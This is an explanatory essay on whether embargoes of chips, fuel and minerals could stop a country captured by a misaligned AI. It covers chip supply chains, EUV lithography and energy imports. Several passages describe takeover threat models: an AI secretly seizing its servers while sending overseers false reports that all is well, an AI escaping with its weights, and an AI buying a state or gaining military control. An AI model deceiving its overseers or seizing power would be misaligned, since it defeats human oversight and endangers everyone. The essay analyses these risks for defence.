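# Could outside states starve an AI-captured country of chips, energy and minerals?

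## The captured country and the argument from dependence

An embargo is a refusal by states to supply certain goods to another state. Governments use embargoes to weaken an enemy's army, slow a weapons programme or force a change of policy. A few writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have touched on using them against a country controlled by a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. Other states might limit such an AI by cutting off what the country cannot produce itself, since no country makes the most advanced computer chips alone and many import most of their fuel or minerals.

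Hardly anyone has written about this idea at length. Most of the relevant literature is about ordinary states (above all China under American export controls), states that lead in AI under a human government, or coups in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Its findings apply to an AI-controlled country only by analogy.

### What counts as a captured country

A *captured country* is one whose government, armed forces and main industries act on the aims of a misaligned AI, openly or not. Countries the AI does not control are *outside states*, and those that act together form the *outside coalition*.

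The words "openly or not" matter, because outside states will not embargo a country they believe humans still control. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described one scenario in which the AI takes over the servers it runs on, its overseers keep getting reports that all is well, and people keep building chips, factories and robots for it. He expected a takeover to start in secret, partly because the chips are relatively easy to find and attack in the earliest phase. The argument from dependence therefore applies to a capture that outside states have noticed.

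The captured country could be large or small. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes one way an AI system could capture a smaller state. War makes fast, autonomous weapons more valuable, so a government under threat may give an AI system access to military data and control over some decisions. If that system is misaligned, it gains information, power and room to pursue hidden aims. This is a hypothesis, and it is strongest for fragile states in long conflicts. Requiring a human in each decision might preserve the power to override the system. The argument from dependence is easiest to make for a captured fragile state, because it would import nearly every advanced good it used. The argument matters most for a captured United States or China, but it is harder to make there because either country would begin with a great many AI chips, a strong army and a broad industrial base.

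A country that merely leads in AI differs from a captured one because people with differing aims still run it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, emphasizes this point. American companies compete to sell their technology abroad, and many Americans would dislike shutting other democracies out of trade. A captured country might have no such restraints. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who also write about human governments, propose a deterrence system called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals answer one state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The sabotage would attack the AI project itself, whereas an embargo would only deny it supplies.

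A country under a human dictator who uses AI is closer to a captured country. Dictators have so far needed supporters to administer the state and put down revolts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how an automated army and police, loyal to one person, would end that need. The essay *AI-enabled coups* argues that this threat and AI takeover develop in similar ways, and that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first. To a supplier of chips or fuel, the dictator's country and the captured country look much the same, because the factories and ports are the same. But the two rulers may respond differently to threats. A dictator who fears for his life can accept a bargain. Shulman told Patel that a rogue AI may care little about losing individual copies of itself, so long as some copies survive with the means to rebuild.

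Finally, an AI may be loose on the internet with no state behind it. Its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, have escaped, and it rents or steals computing power wherever it can. An embargo on a country would not affect it, because it has no territory and the machines it uses are in the outside states. Shulman also described how such an AI could acquire a state. It might offer advanced technology to a government at odds with the rest of the world, such as North Korea, in return for workers and server farms. The country would count as captured once its government, army and industry acted on the AI's aims.

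### Why an AI would need physical goods

Although software costs almost nothing to copy, an AI still depends on physical supplies. Every running copy occupies a chip, and the chip needs electricity, cooling and a building in good repair. Ajeya Cotra works through these needs in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI with no people to help it would have to operate robots just to keep the power on. To grow, it could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by shrinking its models and making its code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, it would need high-purity quartz, silicon wafers, lithography machines, new buildings and new power stations. On this basis, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough machinery to keep running and copying themselves without any humans. She thinks today's systems clearly lack the abilities this takes.

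Chips also age. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the typical life cycle of AI chips at a few years. But companies often replace working chips when better ones go on sale. A country under embargo would run its chips until they failed, so it could use them for longer.

An embargo restricts the yearly supply of new chips but doesn't remove the *compute stock*, the working AI chips a country already has. Shulman pointed out that better software improves every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only chips not yet made. An AI could therefore keep improving for a while without new chips. How much it would need them depends on its goal. It may need little more than repairs and replacements to hold one country, but it probably needs growth to overpower all the others.

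An AI chip begins at a design firm such as Nvidia, whose engineers lay out the processor with specialised software. Most design firms own no factory and send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others (Toews 2023, *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*). Another company supplies the wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. In the foundry's *fab*, the factory that turns wafers into chips, lithography machines print the circuit by shining light through a patterned mask, or bouncing it off one, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive photoresist. The fab washes away the soluble parts of the coating, etches the silicon beneath, strips off the rest and repeats the process for the next layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while deep ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light to print coarser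 ones; only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines (Dylan, *Challenges to Chokepoints*). Other factories, mainly in South Korea, make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins processor and memory into one unit. Once the units have been tested, an assembler mounts them in servers, and a data centre connects the servers to one another and to electricity.

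According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, chipmaking involves more than a thousand process steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals for some chips, figures that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) repeats. No stage can replace another, so a country with spare lithography machines but no memory still cannot produce AI chips. Market shares can hide this problem, because a country may hold a large part of the chip industry by value and still lack one small input with no substitute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that "no actor is fully autonomous", because American designers need Asian fabs, the fabs need foreign equipment, and the equipment makers need specialised parts from several countries.

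Even a country that owns chip factories depends on outside suppliers. Toews, a venture investor, expects that if China invaded Taiwan, where most of the leading fabs are, the fabs would be useless to it even if they survived the fighting. A leading-edge fab needs a constant supply of materials, equipment and services, and he expects the suppliers to refuse to sell to China. His argument is about an ordinary state, but it depends on how fabs work, so it also applies to a captured country.

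### The five premises

The argument from dependence needs five claims:

1. The captured country needs inputs that it cannot make.
2. Losing those inputs would stop it before it reached its aims, despite stocks and rationing.
3. The outside states that hold the inputs would withhold them, and would keep doing so.
4. The captured country could not get round them by smuggling, pressure or conquest.
5. It could not build replacements in time.

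Much of the writing on chips and power addresses only the first claim and looks for *chokepoints*, suppliers or steps that have no close substitute and are hard to copy or design around. Dylan, who interviewed former American and Dutch officials about ASML, asks whether owning a chokepoint gives a state *leverage*, the power to change what another state does by threatening to withhold something. Leverage works only on a government that might give in. The argument from dependence doesn't require this, because an embargo could exhaust an AI that never gives in. But the suppliers would have to carry out the threat and bear the losses, perhaps for years.

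### Slowing the country or stopping it

The argument from dependence can conclude either that an embargo slows the captured country, which is the weak version, or that an embargo stops it, which is the strong version.

The weak conclusion requires only that the country needs something that is costly to replace, that some suppliers refuse to sell it, and that the ways around them are slower or more expensive than open trade. American export controls on China are a real example, though the target is an ordinary state. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese chipmakers use older lithography machines to make chips close to the frontier. The process is inefficient and very costly, yet production is growing far faster than American policymakers had expected. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic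 and International Studies, presents the controls as half of a strategy to restrict China's computing power while the United States and its partners expand their own. A government in that kind of race only needs its rival to fall behind.

The strong conclusion holds only if all five premises do. A country that can make the inputs itself doesn't depend on suppliers. An embargo comes too late if the country already has enough chips to achieve its aims, and Toews notes that a considerable stock of AI chips would stay in use even if no new ones came from Taiwan. A large supplier may keep selling, or abandon the embargo after a year. Even if every supplier holds firm, the country may buy through front companies, threaten a neighbour into relenting, or seize the source of supply by force. And if home production starts early enough, the country loses only time and money.

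A little notation shows how the timing fits together. Count months from the start of the embargo. Let *S* be the month in which shortages halt the AI's programme, *A* the month in which the AI would reach its aims if nothing halted it, *H* the month in which foreign supplies resume (because the coalition breaks or the country gets round it), and *R* the month in which adequate home-made replacements arrive. The strong conclusion requires:

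*S* < *A*, *S* < *H* and *S* < *R*

Premise 1 makes *S* finite, because a country that lacks nothing never runs short. *S* comes before *A* by premise 2, before *H* by premises 3 and 4 together, and before *R* by premise 5.

Even when all three inequalities hold, the halt lasts only until *H* or *R*, whichever comes first. In a hypothetical case where shortages halt the programme after 24 months and home production begins after 60, with the embargo still in force, the pause lasts 36 months. To make it permanent, the outside states would have to act during the pause, for example by disarming the country, unless its machines decayed beyond repair in the meantime.

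An argument that needs five premises can also be much weaker than any one of them. If each premise had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chances have to be conditional because the premises affect one another. If the country is strong enough to threaten its suppliers, premises 3 and 4 both become doubtful, and a stockpile that lasts a long time gives it more time to build, which weakens premise 5.

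A delay lets the outside states gain on the captured country only if they lose less time than it does. A Forethought essay imagines the United States breaking off trade after developing human-level AI, and guesses that output in every country might briefly fall to a third of its previous level. The essay also suggests that a few weeks of slower growth may seem a small loss when economies double every year or faster, which would make the delay less valuable still. These are one essayist's guesses, and they depend on growth rates that no economy has ever reached.

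### The nearest published work

The most direct published answer is a short exchange in the interview with Shulman. Patel asked whether an AI's reliance on complex global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this reliance would be little help to the AI's opponents if it stays hidden, because the world's suppliers would then build whatever it needs. If the AI reveals itself early, he thought, the supply chain adds some constraints, and large server farms are easy to identify and attack. He called this "a relative limitation early on", which amounts to the weak conclusion. In his view, a centralised supply chain protects people mainly by letting governments regulate AI before any takeover begins. He gave no figures and did not describe the steps of an embargo.

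Forethought's essay on economic growth comes closest to this question. It considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient and concludes that a determined leading country could withstand the losses from cutting itself off. But the country in that essay is an ordinary state with more than half of world output, and it leaves the trading system by choice. A captured country might have a smaller economy, and other states would decide when to cut it off.

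Proposals to restrain AI through the chip supply mostly target the period Shulman stressed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that a coalition controlling advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could deter states outside it from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the concentration of the chip industry as an asset governments should preserve, partly because it leaves fewer facilities to watch. Both assume that human governments are still in charge everywhere.

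An essay in Forethought's newsletter considers how other states could use their supply leverage against the leading AI power, the United States. It suggests that middle powers, states with some weight in the chip industry but no frontier AI of their own, could win access to American AI by threatening to sell chips and equipment to China instead. It also warns that a United States with superintelligence might become strong enough to dominate without its allies' continued support, and proposes that the allies demand kill switches on American data centres before then. The essay is about an ordinary state, but a captured country poses the same timing problem, because an embargo that would have halted it one year may come too late the next.

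## Which steps in chipmaking each country lacks

The first premise of the argument from dependence is that the captured country needs inputs it cannot make. This is true of every country for advanced chips, but the gaps differ widely. South Korea has nearly all the factories it would need to finish an AI chip, though it imports much of what those factories use. The Netherlands assembles the world's most important chipmaking machine but has no fab that uses it for production.

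Evidence from ordinary trade applies to a captured country only if the AI takes over the factories on its territory intact, along with people or robots able to run them.

### What makes a step a chokepoint

Dylan gives three criteria for a chokepoint: it has few substitutes, it has high barriers to entry, and it is hard to innovate around. Dylan derives these from low elasticity of demand, which means that buyers cut their purchases only a little when the price rises.

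An embargo on a chipmaking product fails in any of three cases. If the product has good substitutes, the country will use one. If the barriers to making it are low, the country will soon make its own. If another technique gives a similar chip, the country may never need the product again.

ASML's EUV machines fully meet the first criterion. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, confirms that nobody else makes them. The barriers to making them are also high. Dylan cites estimates that EUV took tens of billions of dollars to develop, and ASML spent €4.7 billion on research across all its products in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* says China has spent $150 billion, partly to replicate this technology, and still has no alternative of its own.

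Whether engineers can find a way around EUV is harder to judge. Dylan lists three rival techniques: writing patterns with many beams of electrons, using materials that arrange themselves into patterns, and nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. People cite nanoimprint most often, but its stamps wear out too quickly at such small sizes, and the Japanese firm Canon has not solved this despite years of investment. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) describes a Chinese start-up, Yuanjiwei, that wants to replace silicon with materials a few atoms thick and hopes to match "5-nanometre" chips by 2029 without EUV. (Such names label generations of manufacturing. Newer generations have smaller numbers, but no part of the chip need be that size.) For now the company's design kit covers only 500-nanometre chips, so its plan is weak evidence that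 EUV can be avoided.

Multiple patterning is the method that already works. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine prints one layer of the chip in several passes, each with its own mask, which puts the lines closer together than a single pass allows. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian news item that relays American reporting, they can print 28-nanometre-class features in one pass and 7-nanometre-class features in several. The extra passes cause more alignment errors and leave fewer usable chips. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that SMIC, China's main foundry, has used this method to place transistor gates closer together than Intel does in its 18A process, though this costs far more than using EUV.

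EUV is therefore a chokepoint for making advanced chips cheaply and in large numbers, but it is less clear that a country needs it to make them at all. A captured country might not care about profit, but without EUV it would still need more machines, wafers and electricity for every working chip.

A large market share is not enough to make a chokepoint. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that American firms took 46 per cent of the world's chip design revenue in 2021. But Huawei designs its own processors in China, so a captured China that lost American designs would still have chips, though worse ones. An analyst told Kwang and Lee that China already sets prices for the whole industry in older types of chip, but other countries also have older fabs and could expand them. A single component can still be a chokepoint. The World Economic Forum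 article describes Trumpf and Zeiss, the German makers of the lasers and mirrors in EUV machines, as irreplaceable.

Shares can also mislead because statistics usually count companies by nationality, while an embargo applies to territory. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has fabs in Arizona that a captured United States would control. ASML is Dutch, but some of its most important factories are in California.

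### Who performs each step

The table gives percentages for design and lithography. For other steps it describes the market in words, which shows who leads but not by how much. The processor entry relies partly on a market analyst's remark in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that every leading AI chip still runs through TSMC's factories. He was talking about TSMC's prospects, and his claim is loose because Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs.

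| Step | Leading countries | Leading firms | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, with China and others behind | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm; Huawei | American firms had 46% of revenue in 2021, according to Kwang and Lee |
| Design software | United States | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Three firms lead |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | ASML | One firm, 100% |
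| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands, Japan | ASML, Nikon | ASML has 98.7% in 2026, according to bin.ua |
| Etching and deposition tools | United States, Japan | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | A few large firms |
| Inspection tools | United States | KLA; ASML's unit in San Jose | One leader with several rivals |
| Pure silicon and wafers | Japan, Germany, United States | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Wacker | A small number of producers |
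| Photoresist | Japan | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan has a near monopoly in specialty chemicals, according to the World Economic Forum |
| Leading-edge processors | Taiwan, then South Korea and the United States | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC makes most or all of the leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung; also Micron | The two Korean firms supply most of it |
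| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC, ASE | TSMC leads for AI chips |

Besides etching tools, a fab needs deposition tools, which lay down thin films of material, and inspection tools, which detect defects. The supply of all three is less concentrated than that of EUV lithography machines, but they may still be chokepoints, because a country embargoed by both American and Japanese toolmakers would have few other suppliers.

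### How an EUV machine works

The difficulty of copying an EUV machine begins with its light. No ordinary lamp or laser gives enough light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the machine makes it by blasting tin. Accounts by ASML, the trade magazine Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* and Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* together give this sequence:

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide, into a vacuum at 70 metres per second.
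2. A weak laser pulse hits each droplet in flight and flattens it into a pancake.
3. A much stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma, a hot gas in which the tin atoms have lost up to 13 electrons each. The plasma gives off radiation that includes EUV light.
4. A mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight collects this light and sends it on.
5. More mirrors guide the light to the patterned mask, then shrink the reflected pattern and focus it on the wafer.
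6. The machine moves the wafer slightly and prints the same layer of the next chip.

TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* gives a rate of 50,000 tin droplets a second. The laser has to hit each droplet twice, so it fires 100,000 times a second, the rate World of Photonics reports for Trumpf's 30-kilowatt laser. The second pulse heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The rest of the machine has to work in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss builds each mirror from hundreds of layers that are only nanometres thick.

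ASML's current standard machine prints about 220 wafers an hour. Its newer High NA machine collects light over a wider angle and can print finer details.

**Where the parts come from.** An ASML division in San Diego, formerly the American firm Cymer, makes the EUV light source, which has more than 450,000 components by Dylan's count. The site also makes light sources for DUV machines, according to ASML's *San Diego at a glance*. The laser and mirrors come from Germany. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) also lists precision parts from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands and has about 5,100 suppliers in total. Its annual report lists as a risk its heavy dependence on a few suppliers for key parts it can't buy elsewhere.

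So the Netherlands, the United States and Germany each need the other two to build an EUV machine. If any one of them withheld its part, production would stop once ASML had used up its stock of that part. That makes an embargo on EUV machines easy to start, but it also means that if an AI captured one of the three, the rest of the world would have no new machines either.

ASML builds few lithography machines. Its *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 standard and four High NA, along with 279 DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that the company plans to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. ASML wants to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 per cent in 2028, which would allow roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In the third quarter of 2026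 it earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each.

ASML is the only company that assembles EUV machines, and it ships so few that outside states could know where each one goes. ASML says it can use remote telemetry, the data a machine sends back to its maker, to account for every EUV machine it has installed. A captured country could cut that connection, but it still could not order another machine unnoticed.

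**Why installed machines still need ASML.** A captured country would still have the machines already in its fabs, but keeping them productive would be harder. EUV machines explode tin, and *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, an older account from the laser maker TRUMPF, explains that a flow of hydrogen has to keep tin particles off the laser optics. At the time, TRUMPF was still working towards having the machines available 90 per cent of the time.

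ASML stations engineers near its customers' fabs, and some of their work depends entirely on their skill. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which people learn by experience and no one has automated. ASML says engineers with the right expertise are scarce and seldom available from other industries. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

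The dependence isn't total, though. ASML warns shareholders that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire another company to do it. About 95 per cent of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and most of them are older DUV machines, which probably makes DUV lithography much easier to sustain under an embargo than EUV. Some of the engineers would also be inside the captured country. ASML has EUV support staff in Chandler, Arizona, for instance, and an AI that controlled the United States could force or pay them to work and to teach others. New mirrors and laser parts would be harder to obtain than know-how.

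### Removing one country at a time

Suppose an AI captures a country and every other state stops trading with it on the same day. The country keeps all the factories on its soil, including foreign-owned ones, but gets no more machines, parts, materials or outside help. The last column of the next table gives the best chip it could make on machines it already has, while its stocks last. The entries in that column are inferred from where the plants are, because no published study seems to have examined this scenario.

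| Captured country | What it would still have | What it would lose | Best chip it could still make |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design firms and software; etching, deposition and inspection tools; light sources; Intel's fabs and TSMC's in Arizona | New lithography machines; German mirrors and lasers; Japanese materials; most high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging | Processors at or near the leading edge, mostly with ordinary memory |
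| China | Huawei's designs; SMIC's fabs; large makers of ordinary memory; packaging plants; many DUV machines | ASML's DUV machines and service; Japanese parts and materials; foreign design software | Processors of about the 7-nanometre class or somewhat finer, at high cost |
| Taiwan | The world's leading fabs and AI packaging; some advanced memory | American designs and software; Korean memory; EUV parts and service; Japanese materials | The best processors in the world, but complete AI chips only as far as memory allows |
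| South Korea | Samsung's leading-edge fabs; both of the largest makers of high-bandwidth memory; packaging plants | American designs and software; EUV parts and service; Japanese materials | A complete AI chip at or near the leading edge |
| Japan | Wafers, photoresist and other chemicals; etching and deposition tools; Nikon's DUV machines | EUV machines; leading-edge processors; Korean memory | Older processors in volume, advanced ones at most in small numbers |
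| Netherlands | ASML's designs, software and assembly halls; makers of older chips | Light sources, lasers and mirrors; all advanced chips | Older chips, such as those in cars |

**The Netherlands and Japan.** The Dutch company NXP designs and fabricates chips, contrary to the World Economic Forum article's claim that the Dutch do neither, but its chips are not the kind that run large AI systems. Less than one per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, as Casteels notes, so few European fabs are buying new machines. A captured Netherlands could finish the lithography machines ASML had already started building, but would then lack light sources even for many DUV machines.

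Japan would be better placed because it makes materials that almost every fab needs and much of the equipment. It lacks a large leading-edge industry. Rapidus, a government-backed company, is developing advanced manufacturing there, but in the third quarter of 2026 Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States together accounted for 99 per cent of ASML's equipment sales, according to Tom's Hardware, leaving one per cent for the rest of Asia, including Japan. That is only one quarter, and Japan has bought machines at other times. Still, a captured Japan could more easily threaten other countries' chipmaking than equip its own data centres.

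**The United States.** American fabs make leading-edge chips, but fewer than Taiwan's. According to the World Economic Forum article, TSMC's Arizona site is expected to make chips a generation behind those from its Taiwanese fabs, even once all the Arizona fabs are running. Intel also makes advanced processors. It has printed more than a million wafers on High NA machines and plans to use the machines in its next process, 14A, in 2028. The United States took 13 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, against 32 per cent for Taiwan, 31 per cent for South Korea and 23 per cent for China. These figures show where fabs are expanding, not how many machines each country already has.

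A captured United States would therefore run short of memory and packaging before it ran short of processor designs or fabs. The American company Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, but much of its advanced production is in Taiwan and Japan. An AI chip can work with ordinary memory, but it is idle more often while data loads, so the country would need more chips and more electricity to do the same work. How much more would depend on the software, which the AI might be able to redesign.

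An embargo on the United States would also damage the outside coalition's chip industry. ASML's EUV light sources come from San Diego, which the AI would control, so ASML would have none, and fabs in Taiwan and South Korea would lose their normal supply of spare parts for the sources they already have. Neither side could build a new EUV machine until it had learned to make the other side's components. The coalition would begin with more leading-edge fabs and nearly all the memory chip production, while the captured country would have the design software and many of the etching tools.

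**Taiwan and South Korea.** The claim that a captured country could not make AI chips is weakest for these two countries. Both have leading-edge fabs with EUV machines. South Korea also has SK Hynix and Samsung, the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung makes processors too. An AI that captured South Korea could, at least for a time, design a chip, manufacture it, add the memory and package it all within the country. It would still need the foreign design software already on Korean computers, but losing updates would matter little at first.

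Taiwan would make better processors but have less memory to put beside them. Micron's plants there produce some high-bandwidth memory, but far less than South Korea does, and the shortage would limit how many complete AI chips Taiwan could make. The outside states would have lost the factories that make most of their AI chips, and Taiwan's newest processors would be better than any they could make.

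South Korea and Taiwan would both lack the supplies upstream of the fab, because they import EUV machines and their parts, along with many of the chemicals and wafers. The premise holds for them in a limited form, because they could make advanced chips today but could not sustain the industry that makes them. Whether this ability is enough depends on how long the imported supplies last.

**China.** China has the weakest leading-edge processors of the four big chipmaking countries, but the most experience working without foreign machines. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has always kept EUV machines out of China. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said that China's chip industry still uses DUV while it develops its own EUV equipment, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A Chinese company has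 shown a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai, but *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that one of the company's models produces just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds.

The most advanced chip made in China in late 2025 was Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, manufactured by SMIC. Kwang and Lee report that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it to perform about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Its successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went into a phone that Huawei presented on 1 October 2026. The new chip uses a technique called Logic Folding, which shortens signal paths and, Huawei claims, packs transistors more densely. Huawei forecasts that this approach will match the transistor density of a conventional 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but density alone wouldn't make the chips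 cheap or plentiful.

China has also begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. HotHardware reports plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 ASML shipped in 2025. The Chinese machines trail ASML's in performance and reliability and need critical parts from abroad, mostly from Japan. In an analysis cited by bin.ua, the AI Futures Project expects commercial use only in the mid-2030s. Both accounts could be right, because a first machine may spend many months in a fab before engineers trust it with production.

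In July 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it. Even if one did, a single machine would be more useful for study than for mass production, because a big fab needs many machines and each machine needs parts.

A captured China would therefore have no official EUV supply to lose. The main lithography supplies that an embargo could still cut off are older machines, servicing, and the Japanese parts inside China's own machines. China still buys older machines legally, and ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from the country. The MATCH Act, a bill before the American Congress, would ban companies from selling advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers or servicing them.

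## Dependence on imported energy, gases and minerals

Data centres run on electricity, and fabs need electricity and a steady supply of gases and metals that few countries produce. A captured country could own every machine needed to make chips and still lack the fuel to run them. Countries' dependence on imports of these supplies is almost the reverse of their dependence on others for chipmaking. Taiwan and South Korea have the fabs but import nearly all their fuel. The United States and China produce most of their own energy but would find it harder to finish the best AI chips alone.

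The evidence comes from ordinary states that lost supplies through war or a trade dispute.

### Which countries import their fuel

| Country | Share of energy imported | Main fuels | Routes for imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None on balance; a net exporter | Oil and gas, mostly home-produced | Crude oil mainly by pipeline from Canada |
| China | About a fifth to a quarter | Home-mined coal; imported oil and some imported gas | Sea; pipelines from Russia, Central Asia and Myanmar |
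| Taiwan | About 97% | Oil, coal and gas | Sea only |
| Japan | About 85% | Oil, coal and gas | Sea only |
| South Korea | About 80%, or over 90% if nuclear fuel counts as imported | Oil, coal, gas and nuclear | Sea only, because North Korea blocks the land route |

The figure for Taiwan comes from Bloomberg, as cited in Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026), and covers all energy, including electricity, petrol and factory fuel. The other shares are approximate and based on official statistics and data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy data. South Korea has two figures because the IEA counts the heat from a nuclear reactor as domestic energy even when the uranium is imported, while South Korea's own statistics count that heat as imported.

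The United States exports more energy than it imports, and the surplus equals about a tenth of its consumption. It still imports more than six million barrels of crude oil a day, mostly from Canada, because many of its refineries suit heavier oil than American wells produce. It also imports nearly all its uranium. Nuclear plants supply almost a fifth of its electricity, but a reactor needs new fuel only every 18 to 24 months. An embargo would make some fuels more expensive in a captured United States but would not shut down its data centres.

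China imports over 70 per cent of its crude oil and about 40 per cent of its gas. But domestic coal provides more than half of its electricity, and hardly any of its power stations burn oil. If outside states cut off China's oil, lorries, aircraft, building machinery and chemical plants would be disrupted long before data centres were. The cutoff would therefore hinder an AI trying to build new industries quickly much more than one that only needed to keep its existing chips running. Pipelines from Russia would also keep some oil and gas flowing unless Russia joined the embargo.

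Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on energy imported by ship. Before the 2026 war in the Gulf, the Middle East supplied 90 per cent of Japan's crude oil but only about 11 per cent of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid for shipping. *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline* (Silver, 2026) quotes an energy analyst as saying that Japan imports all its energy and would go dark without LNG. The analyst exaggerated the first point, since hydropower, solar panels and reactors provide about 15 per cent of Japan's energy. But Japan has long depended on imports, and the United States exploited that dependence with its oil embargo of 1941.

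The countries most likely to lead in AI are therefore not the easiest to starve of fuel. American and Chinese companies train most of the strongest systems, and both countries could power them from their own coal, gas and rivers. A fuel embargo would threaten a captured Taiwan or South Korea much more, and those are the two countries for which premise 1 is weakest, given the evidence about chipmaking.

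### How much output a lost input costs

A country may import an input without needing it badly. How badly it needs the input depends on how easily something else can replace it, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. When σ is zero, nothing can replace the input, so a factory that gets 30 per cent fewer engines makes 30 per cent fewer cars, however many seats and windscreens it has. The higher σ is, the more easily producers can use something else.

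A common model has two inputs, the scarce one and everything else, and keeps the elasticity constant. Let *a* be the scarce input's share of the value of output, and let *x* be the fraction of its normal supply that remains. If the supply of everything else doesn't change, output as a fraction of its former level is:

[(1 − *a*) + *a* · *x*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose the scarce input is worth 4 per cent of output and its supply falls by 30 per cent, so *a* is 0.04 and *x* is 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.1, *r* is −9. Then 0.7 to the power −9 is about 24.8, the bracket comes to 1.95, and 1.95 to the power −1/9 is 0.928, so output falls by about 7 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and for a much deeper cut.

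| Elasticity | Loss of output if supply falls 30% | Loss of output if supply falls 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 26% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 9% |

A moderate shortage does far less damage if a country can substitute even slightly for the missing input. Raising the elasticity of substitution from zero to 0.1 reduces the loss from 30 per cent to 7 per cent, but it hardly helps when supply falls by 90 per cent. An embargo could therefore be ruinous if nearly all suppliers join it, but may do almost no harm if most ignore it.

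The elasticity usually rises with time, as firms alter their machines and find other suppliers, and is usually higher for a whole economy than for a single factory. For example, a glassworks may be unable to run without gas, but its customers can buy plastic bottles. The model treats all output alike, but an AI might care only about chips, weapons and robots, and could protect their production by giving data centres and fabs first claim on power.

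### Germany without Russian gas

Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Germans argued over whether their country could afford to stop buying it. That March, *What if?*, a paper by Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors, estimated that immediately ending Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent. The paper's severe case assumed that Germany would replace some of the Russian gas but still have 30 per cent less gas overall.

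The formula gives a similar result. Gas, oil and coal together made up about 4 per cent of German spending, and gas alone about 1.2 per cent. With the gas share, a 30 per cent cut in supply and an elasticity of 0.1, output falls by about 2.8 per cent.

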